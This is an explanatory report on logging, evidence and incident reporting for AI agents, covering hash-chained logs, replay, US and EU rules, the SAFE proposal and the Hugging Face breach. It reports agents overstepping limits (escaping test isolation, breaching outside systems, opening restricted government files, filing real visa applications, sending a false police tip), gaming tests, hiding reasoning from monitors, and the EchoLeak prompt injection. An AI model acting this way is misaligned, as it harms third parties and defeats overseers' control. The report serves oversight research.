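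When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so the record should include the source of each message as well as its text. About 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board during a test in July 2026, according to an investigation cited by Infosecurity Magazine. An investigator reading one agent's log would have seen the instructions it received without knowing who first issued them.

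Few organisations seem to keep all this. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, said in a presentation that its customers lack logs of prompts and replies, model version histories, and traces of agents' decisions. It warned, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." AWS sells logging services, but the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that does not, gives similar advice. It tells organisations to collect prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes in advance, because otherwise it can be hard to prove what an agent did or which data it opened.

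### Matching the record to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues connect each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. Their framework borrows from accident investigation, which traces a chain of causes back from the final mistake to the organisation behind it. For agents, they divide the chain into three parts:

- system factors, which come from how developers trained and built the agent, such as its training data, standing instructions and harness
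- contextual factors, which come from the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a malicious web page
- cognitive errors, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly

The last category describes observable faults in an agent's behaviour and does not assume that the agent has a humanlike mind. Ezell and colleagues treat these faults as the step closest to the harm, with system and contextual factors contributing to them.

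In the refund case, the cognitive error was treating a missing reply as a failed payment. The contextual factors included a slow payment service and an agent that couldn't see the result of its own action, a problem on Ezell and colleagues' list. The system factor might be the harness update, if the new version stopped waiting for a reply too soon. Each part of the chain needs a different repair, and the shop could make all of them.

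According to their table, standing instructions and harness logs mainly help to identify system factors, while users' prompts and tool information help to identify contextual ones. The model's reasoning, its actions and the log's timestamps help with all three kinds of factors. A company that keeps only prompts and replies, as a simple chatbot log does, would therefore miss much of what went wrong inside the harness or a tool.

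Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case investigators ask for it. The report would contain the exact model version, the tools involved and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete log, a history of changes to the model and harness, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket. This protects customers' private messages better than including all of this in every report, but it relies on the company to keep the complete records intact.

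Ezell and colleagues' framework generates hypotheses and has had little testing. They apply it to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers found and the company then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or had recognized them and followed them anyway. They say that deciding between these explanations would require the emails, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and the details of Microsoft's repair. Those requests are reasonable, but nobody outside Microsoft can check whether that evidence would have been enough.

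### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST (standards), NSA (intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) published voluntary advice for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The document uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where most people would write "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order requires this wording in official documents. The term doesn't mean that the agents are smarter than people.

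NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether explicit or implied. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An agent could also cause a control incident outside computer security, for example by moving machinery or money without authority.

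These definitions are narrower than the ordinary meaning of "incident". The double refund, which cost the shop $90, probably wasn't significant enough to count. EchoLeak would not count either, because the agencies treat an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed. That makes sense for a document about keeping agents under control, since an attack needs a different remedy from an agent that exceeds its task unprompted. But an organisation that collected only control incidents would have no report of EchoLeak to learn from.

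The operator also needs the agent's inputs to apply the definition. If an agent sends files to a stranger, the event may be a control incident or the result of a hidden instruction in a web page, and an operator who did not save the page can't tell which. Near misses also depend on the record, since a refused tool call may be the only trace of an agent trying to exceed its limits.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices for collecting and preserving evidence. After an incident, the developer should preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), intermediate copies from training, the environments in which the agents ran, network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls. It should also keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs, including each agent's written reasoning, that let an investigator reconstruct the agent's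 trajectory (the ordered record of what it received, produced and did during a task). The agencies recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host (the computer the agent runs on) and the network, and preventing agents from interfering with monitors and logs.

Staff can easily forget to preserve the environment after a break-in, because the natural response is to wipe the affected machines and start again. The guidance recommends rebuilding the machines, so staff need to copy them first. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should check that logging works before they restart the agents. This is sensible, because a logging fault that left gaps in the record of the first incident could do the same in the next.

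The duty to preserve weights and environments extends only as far as an investigation needs. The developer will usually have to judge what is needed before any outsider knows what to ask for. National Law Review also advises companies to reconcile these practices with privacy law and their own deletion schedules before an incident, because a routine deletion could otherwise destroy the evidence.

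NIST may issue more detailed advice. It plans work that could update its log management guide to cover AI telemetry, the origin of data and forensic evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made logging compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk, but the duty hasn't taken effect. These systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. Article 12 of the AI Act requires them to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and help its provider and the organisation using it monitor its performance.

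For most systems the Act doesn't list which events to log. It sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features:

- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

This list includes the human check, which many logs omit, but leaves out refused actions and the model version. A provider that recorded only the listed items would therefore have a poor record of an agent.

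Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. These duties cover only logs under each party's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change the period. An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

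The shop's refund agent would not normally be high-risk, so these articles would not require the shop to log anything. The Act also largely excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, which is when the incidents covered by the American guidance occur. The two documents therefore overlap very little, since the Act will impose duties on some systems in use, while the American guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns systems in training and testing.

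Keeping logs for six months would preserve records of some incidents that are discovered too late for a shorter period. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government website and opened non-public files. The agency, Services Australia, did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted before the agency found out, unless someone had noticed the event earlier and extended the period.

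Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. This protects confidential data but leaves the developer without a copy of the evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest limiting who can have such agreements, and keeping logs for longer when an agent can spend money or use someone's accounts. The second suggestion is easier to apply, because the harness already has a list of the tools the agent can use.

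### Harness, host and outside logs

Even a complete harness log describes events only as the harness saw them. In the refund case, three logs give different accounts of the first payment:

| Log | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The agent requested a $90 refund, and no reply came within 30 seconds | Whether the money moved |
| Host | The computer sent an encrypted message to the payment service | What the message contained |
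| Payment service | It paid $90, 31 seconds after the request | Why the agent asked, and that it asked again because no reply had come |

The payment service's log is needed to establish that the first refund succeeded, and the harness log is needed to find out why there was a second. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) makes the same distinction. It suggests that logs kept by the organisation running the agent may better show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may give more insight into the tool's own effects.

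The host's log becomes more useful when an agent writes and runs its own programs. The harness may record only that the agent ran a script and it printed "done", while the host can record which files the script opened, which other programs it started and which addresses it contacted. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

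Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that conventional monitoring of computers and networks may not capture hidden instructions in a document or a change in the model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In the host's logs, an agent reading a malicious email looks like any other program opening an email.

An outside system's records are the most independent of the three, since the system belongs to someone else and keeps running if the agent's computer fails. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions. But an outside log helps only if its owner looks at it. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to contact after its review had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. In *NIST published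 the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving such organisations exposed.

It also has to be possible to link the entries in different logs. If all of the shop's agents use one account, the payment service can't identify which of them requested the refund. Giving each agent its own identity solves part of this problem, and attaching a task number to every request solves most of the rest. The investigator can then match the entries in the three logs even if their clocks differ by a few seconds. A refund that appears in the payment log but not in the harness log would show that the harness had missed something.

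### Why written reasoning may not reveal causes

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which seems to offer something a flight recorder never could. Investigators could learn from the TWA Flight 514 recordings why the plane descended only because the crew happened to discuss it, whereas a reasoning model writes something down nearly every time. This reasoning is sometimes very informative, as in a test described by Ezell and colleagues, where an OpenAI agent openly set out a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its own code.

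However, the text may not describe the process that produced the action. Research by Turpin and colleagues, which Ezell and colleagues cite, found that when researchers influenced a model's answer with a hint, the model could give a plausible explanation that didn't mention the hint. In the refund case, the sentence "The refund failed, so I will try again" fits the other evidence. But that sentence alone can't rule out that the agent would have issued a second refund without writing it, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for persisting after errors.

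Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI's researchers found that when they penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide the bad behaviour. A developer that trains its models to write acceptable reasoning may therefore make that reasoning a less reliable record. Operators should still keep it, because a stated plan to break a rule is a valuable lead, even though the absence of one proves little. Investigators should treat the reasoning like a witness statement and check it against tool calls and results.

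The same caution applies to summaries written by AI. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) reports that CISA's advice treats AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events. A company may use a model to search millions of log entries, but it should keep the originals. The October guidance recommends having people verify the key facts and having models from a different family cross-check them, which reduces the chance that the reviewer shares the blind spots of the agent under investigation.

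### Why replay may not reproduce an event

The record needs the state of the environment as well as the conversation, because running the agent again may not reproduce the failure. If the shop repeats the refund request the next day, the payment service will probably answer promptly and the agent will pay once, so an investigator will not see the slow reply that led to the double payment. Web pages, prices, files and other agents' messages also change between runs.

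The model may also behave differently even when everything around it is the same. Models usually choose each word partly at random. Fixing the random seed and other settings helps, but small rounding differences between computers can still change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different action. An exact repeat becomes less likely as the task gets longer. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has a 99% chance of matching the original, the whole sequence has about a 13% chance of matching (0.99²⁰⁰). The provider may also have withdrawn the model, which makes an exact repeat impossible for an outsider.

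Running the agent many times is more informative than trying for one exact repeat of the incident. The shop could restore the situation just before the second refund, including the missing reply, and run the agent 100 times. Suppose it pays again in 60 of those runs, but in only three of another 100 runs where it has permission to read payment records. That would be good evidence that the missing permission contributed, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. This method needs the exact model, settings and inputs, which is a strong reason to keep them.

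Rerunning the system to reproduce a failure works less well when the failure is rare. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, an investigator who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of never seeing it. Failing to reproduce the incident is then very weak evidence that it didn't happen or that the repair worked.

Developers can also replay a recorded trajectory without running the model, by feeding the stored actions to a new monitor and seeing whether it raises an alarm. The October guidance suggests this as a way to check that strengthened controls would have caught the incident. The test is repeatable because the actions are fixed, but it covers only those actions, and an agent facing the new controls might act differently.

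### How a hash chain exposes later edits

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the software gives each entry a short code, called a hash, calculated from that entry and the hash before it. Changing an early entry therefore alters every later hash.

In a toy version with two-digit codes, each entry has a number that stands for its text. An entry's code is found by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses zero as the previous code.

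| Entry | Number | Original code | Code if someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent requests refund | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Harness refuses access to payment records | 31 | 15 | 16 |
| 3. Agent requests second refund | 45 | 50 | 57 |

For entry 2, the sum is 12 × 7 + 31 = 115, which gives a code of 15. Suppose the company that supplies the harness later changes "refuses" to "allows" to make the agent's mistake look less like the harness's fault. The entry's number would become 32 and its code 16, which would change the final code from 50 to 57. Deleting the entry would change the final code to 29.

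The chain alone wouldn't expose this, because the supplier could recalculate every code and present a consistent log. It can't do that convincingly if it has already given the final code, 50, to the shop or an auditor. Two-digit codes would be easy to match by trial and error, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose codes are 64 characters long. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different log with the same SHA-256 code. The code also reveals almost nothing about the log, so the supplier can share it without disclosing customers' messages.

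The supplier can still rewrite any entries made since it last lodged the code, up to an hour's worth if it lodges one every hour, because nobody else has a code to check them against yet. The chain would also be valid despite a false record if the supplier left an event out from the start or the harness logged the wrong amount. Regular entries that confirm the log is running can reveal a gap, but only a comparison with the host's or the payment service's records is likely to reveal a single missing refund.

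Software for this already exists. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source, hash-chained audit trail for AI agents. The supplier runs the trail and the customer can verify it. Zorz claims that the supplier "cannot edit" the trail. In general, a supplier can edit entries in a hash chain, but a customer who has kept an earlier hash can detect the change by checking the chain against it.

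Privacy law may require a company to delete a customer's message, which would seem to break the chain. To avoid this, the company can build the chain from the messages' codes and store the messages separately. It can then delete a message and keep its code, so the rest of the log still passes the check. It should add a random number to each message before calculating the code, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the code.

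### How much data this produces

Text takes little space, even for a large fleet of agents. Assume that a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock, that each produces 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), and that a token takes four bytes:

*30,000 agents × 50 tokens × 4 bytes = 6,000,000 bytes per second*

*6,000,000 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 518,400,000,000 bytes, or about 518 GB per day*

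That is about 17 MB per agent per day, roughly an eighth of what a fast flight data stream produces in the same time. Six months of data from 30,000 agents would take up about 95 TB, which a company running that many agents could easily afford to store. Compression would reduce the total.

This total leaves out what the agents read, and tool results can be much larger than the model's own text. An agent that works by looking at a screen might save a 200 KB image every five seconds, which is 40,000 bytes a second, compared with 200 for its text. If the whole fleet did this, its log would grow from 518 GB to about 104 TB a day.

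Poor log design can also waste space. A harness commonly sends the model the entire conversation again at each step. If a task has 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends at 200,000 tokens, but a log that saves every input in full will hold 10.1 million, about 50 times as many. The harness can instead save each piece of text once and list which pieces it sent at each step. The list is essential because some harnesses shorten or remove old messages during a long task, and an investigator needs to know what the model received.

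According to Help Net Security, CISA's general advice on logging separates data into what staff must be able to search immediately, what they can retrieve more slowly, and what nobody may change. The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. CISA also warns that logs can be useless if they arrive late, have unreliable timestamps or contain only summaries.

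An operator of agents could keep all text, tool calls and approvals for at least six months, and images for a few weeks. A refused tool call, an alarm or a staff report could lock the images so that they are kept longer, much as an airbag's deployment locks the data in a car's recorder. The shop's double refund might not trigger a lock if refused requests were too common to lock the images every time. Somebody would find the error at the end of the month, when the accounts didn't balance, and the text of the trajectory would still be there.

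## How AI incidents are reported and who holds the evidence

An investigator can ask for an agent's trajectory only after learning that something went wrong. Air traffic controllers and passengers may notice an aircraft in trouble, but an agent that exceeds its task inside a company's test environment may leave evidence only in that company's logs. Outsiders then depend on the company to notice and report the event, unless a victim traces the damage back to the agent.

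### Reporting channels in December 2026

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some developers to report incidents, and the White House began designing a federal process in October 2026. Companies also share some information voluntarily.

| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality and reporter protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
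| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; protects some employees from retaliation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large developers | Much the same as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No whistleblower rules of its own |
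| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model providers | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Authorities must respect confidentiality; EU whistleblower law applies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (rules postponed) | System providers | Death, serious harm, major disruption or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | Same |
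| White House task force | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Process still under design in November |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Organisations training or testing agents | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | The three agencies | Voluntary |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Not public | Other members | Private agreement |
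| SAFE (draft) | Members | Unauthorised access, breaches, some near misses | Four business days | SAFE | Confidential, but no legal protection |

California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result
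- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm (the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage)
- a developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these four covers near misses, and only when they involve deception, so none of them covers an agent that openly ignores a restriction without hurting anyone.

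SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the inquiry, which is more feedback than ASRS can offer a pilot. But the law has no equivalent of the FAA's penalty waiver for companies that report themselves.

The EU has two separate duties to report serious AI incidents. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report since August 2025. A code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and several other developers have signed allows 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The second duty, for high-risk systems, will have little practical effect until the postponed rules start to apply. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka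 and colleagues, 2026) points out that reports on high-risk systems will go to the authorities and not to the public.

The federal process for reporting AI incidents began after Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. Anthropic had told the model to fill out a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. It filed the applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and a few days later put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for them to do so.

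Anthropic itself had reported the visa applications to the government. California's law would not have required the report, since nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that the model deceived its developer. Under the voluntary federal guidance, however, the episode looks much like a control incident.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities with each other, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. Outsiders who find a flaw can write to a developer directly, but even experienced researchers often don't know which inbox to use, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. A report to one developer also doesn't warn others whose models may have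 the same flaw.

Most of these channels take reports only from companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes users and victims among those who could usefully report, and counts near misses as incidents. California does let members of the public report a critical safety incident, but someone harmed by a chatbot would have to know that the channel exists and that the harm meets the threshold.

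### How few incidents reach company filings

Companies listed in the United States must also tell investors about material risks and events. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies disclose it in public filings that carry legal liability, so the filings could in principle be used to check what companies say elsewhere.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often they do. They took 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn from media reports, and matched 307 of them to 21 listed companies. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the following 12 months and recorded the most specific mention they could find:

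| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A directly related legal consequence only | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology and the same harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| A more loosely related warning | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

An investor reading the filings could have found a substantive trace of only seven of the 307 incidents. Those seven mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company whose home-buying algorithm failed, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its Cruise robotaxi business. The filings substantively discussed two of the 42 most severe incidents. Severity had no detectable effect on whether an incident was discussed, though seven cases are too few to reveal one.

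The share of incidents that went undisclosed stayed between 92.5% and 99% in every check that Chincholikar and Chawla ran. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, so the overall figure mainly describes very large companies. The five companies with the most incidents disclosed three of 254, while the others disclosed four of 53. One possible reason for the difference is that a loss has to be enormous to matter to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

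Chincholikar and Chawla caution that the missing incidents don't show that anyone broke the law, because most may not have been material. Their sample omits incidents the media never heard about, as well as 243 incidents involving private companies. The second omission matters because some leading AI developers have been private, though this may change, since Anthropic filed in October 2026 to list its shares.

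Allmendinger and colleagues studied a larger sample and asked an easier question, whether the company had ever warned investors about that type of harm. They used language models to classify 1,901 incidents and the companies' filings from before and after each one, and checked samples against human coders. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. Alphabet's filings already included a warning about the relevant type of risk when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

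In this study too, companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. When a company warns investors in its annual report that chatbots can cause harm, investigators can't tell from that general warning whether a chatbot has actually caused any.

### SAFE, a proposal modelled on aviation

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, proposed a confidential channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

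Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft under which members would report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. Intent "does not determine whether an event is reportable" under the draft, so members would still report an agent that attacked a real company because its instructions described a simulation.

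The deadlines start with the victims:

- as soon as possible, tell the affected organisation
- within 72 hours, tell customers whose data may have been exposed
- within four business days, send SAFE a confidential report
- within 30 days, publish preliminary findings where appropriate
- within 90 days, report on progress with repairs

Listed US companies must also disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, so many members will already have staff who can work that fast. Cybersecurity Dive notes that the 30-day deadline is subject to security, legal and investigative constraints, so a reluctant company could easily delay.

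Members would have to preserve nine categories of evidence, including prompts, execution traces, tool calls, agents' identities and permissions, credentials and human approvals. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, a commentary from a company that builds web agents, argues that an event that leaves none of the listed evidence may never be counted as an incident. That is a fair concern about any evidence list, but without one companies could keep even less. Credentials need special care because a preserved password that still works could cause a second breach.

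The supporters mainly argue that companies now investigate incidents in private and don't share what they learn. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs adds that existing schemes for reporting software flaws don't suit agents, because when an agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no faulty code to patch. He expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes cases in which an agent tested a boundary and failed to get through.

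The aviation analogy is looser than the proposal's backers suggest. ASRS excludes accidents and doesn't collect flight recordings, although the Linux Foundation describes it as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the harness is "the flight recorder" and that experts should have access to it after an accident. SAFE would handle serious breaches and the recordings of them, which makes it closer to an accident investigator than to ASRS. Its members would mostly be organisations, whereas ASRS reporters are individuals who can write without asking an employer.

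Critics have focused on the lack of legal protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights, and concludes that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand evidence that a member had preserved for everyone's benefit. TinyFish wrongly calls the FAA's penalty waiver statutory, but SAFE members would have no comparable waiver. The alliance is relying on the existing habit of sharing threat information in cybersecurity. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies that like the draft may still be reluctant to report a damaging incident.

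Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who once reported his own airspace violation to ASRS, raises a different objection in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, which is that SAFE has no public body doing what NASA does for ASRS. The draft lists independent governance among its principles and says no single vendor should control the findings, but it builds the system around participating organisations and admits governments only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, reviewable exceptions. He would let a company correct errors before publication but not decide alone whether publication is safe.

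A reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents had escaped. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft even if nobody reports it, while an AI oversight body that relies on voluntary reports lacks that leverage. Accascina accepted this point but replied that SAFE would at least create a common record.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose reports would matter most, were not members of the Open Secure AI Alliance when it published the SAFE draft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE was not yet a working channel.

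### Who knew what in the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how evidence from one incident can end up with several parties. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several models, mainly one it had never released. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems.

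The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face found the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that the company had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's conference presentation). OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

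Each company held a different part of the evidence. Hugging Face had the logs of its own systems, which showed what the intruders did there but not the instructions they had received or the messages they had sent each other inside OpenAI. OpenAI held the trajectories, the messages and its own network logs. It hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks and to third parties, according to an update to its first notice (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face used forensic specialists of its own.

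OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to assess the agents' behaviour. It asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two organisations published 91 pages of analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page technical report. The analysis concentrates on how the agents used their unsanctioned message board to carry out the attack, which about 700 of them joined. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, and less to get the answers.

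That conclusion is useful, though METR hedged it, because it suggests what to change in the test.

The outside review's dates, 7 to 13 July, were a more serious restriction. The behaviour that led to the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A review limited to those dates can't establish how the behaviour developed in May or why staff didn't act on the warnings in the following weeks. It also leaves out the later week in which OpenAI failed to recognise its own agents. For both periods, the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

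That account is frank about the failures, but it also includes claims that favour the company. In its technical report, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. METR or another outsider could check this by replaying the recorded trajectories through those guardrails, if OpenAI supplied both.

OpenAI revised its public account as it learned more. It added that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and said that the incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular were separate. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such changes as long as each correction has a date, so readers can see what the company knew at each stage. A regulator could require companies to date and keep every version of an incident report.

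Few reporting duties applied to these events. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. No one had died or been injured. The closest category in California's SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The state would also have had to find that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. New York's law was not yet in force. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learned. OpenAI therefore chose the outside investigators and set the dates they could examine.

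### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, which can be long after it happened. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the department in early October, according to Hoefer. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it.

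Nearly all of that delay came before detection. If the tip had counted as a critical safety incident under California law, Anthropic could have taken until late September to find it and still had 15 days to report it. A stricter reporting deadline would save at most a few days. Anthropic would have had to review its logs sooner to shorten the delay substantially.

A report should say when the event happened, when it was detected and when the company told those affected. A long gap between the event and its detection suggests poor monitoring, while a delay in telling those affected after detection suggests that the company hesitated or struggled to identify them. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected the intrusion within days, and OpenAI took about a week after the attack ended to work out that its agents were responsible.

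A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident can reward the company for not looking for incidents. A regulator could counter this by requiring developers to review the logs of agents with internet access within a set number of days. Flores describes a case in which an Alibaba agent called ROME was detected leaving its training environment through an outside log, kept by a cloud firewall. The training team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident, and traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps to the training records. Alibaba's researchers mentioned the incident in a much longer technical paper, and the media took months to notice.

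### Who could hold AI evidence

The developer holds the evidence in most of these cases because it runs the models and already has the logs. But a business that uses an agent may have evidence that the developer lacks, and an outsider could hold a copy of either party's evidence.

| Custodian | Evidence it can hold | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training copies, trajectories, monitoring logs | Has the most complete record and the skill to read it | Can delete, delay or select evidence of its own mistakes |
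| Deployer (the business using the agent) | Permissions, approvals, tool results, effects on customers | Can contradict the developer | May keep little, and may itself be at fault |
| Embedded evaluator | Access to internal logs, perhaps without a copy | Can notice events that nobody reports | Depends on the developer for access |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Can compel disclosure | May punish those who supply evidence; an attractive target for spies |
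| Neutral escrow | Sealed copies of logs, or only their hashes | Survives deletion by the developer | Can't tell whether the original log was complete |

A deployer's logs matter most when the developer has agreed not to store any data. In the hypothetical refund case, the online shop would hold the only record of its agent's permissions and what the payment service reported. But if the shop had set the refund limit badly, it would have the same reason as any developer to get rid of the evidence.

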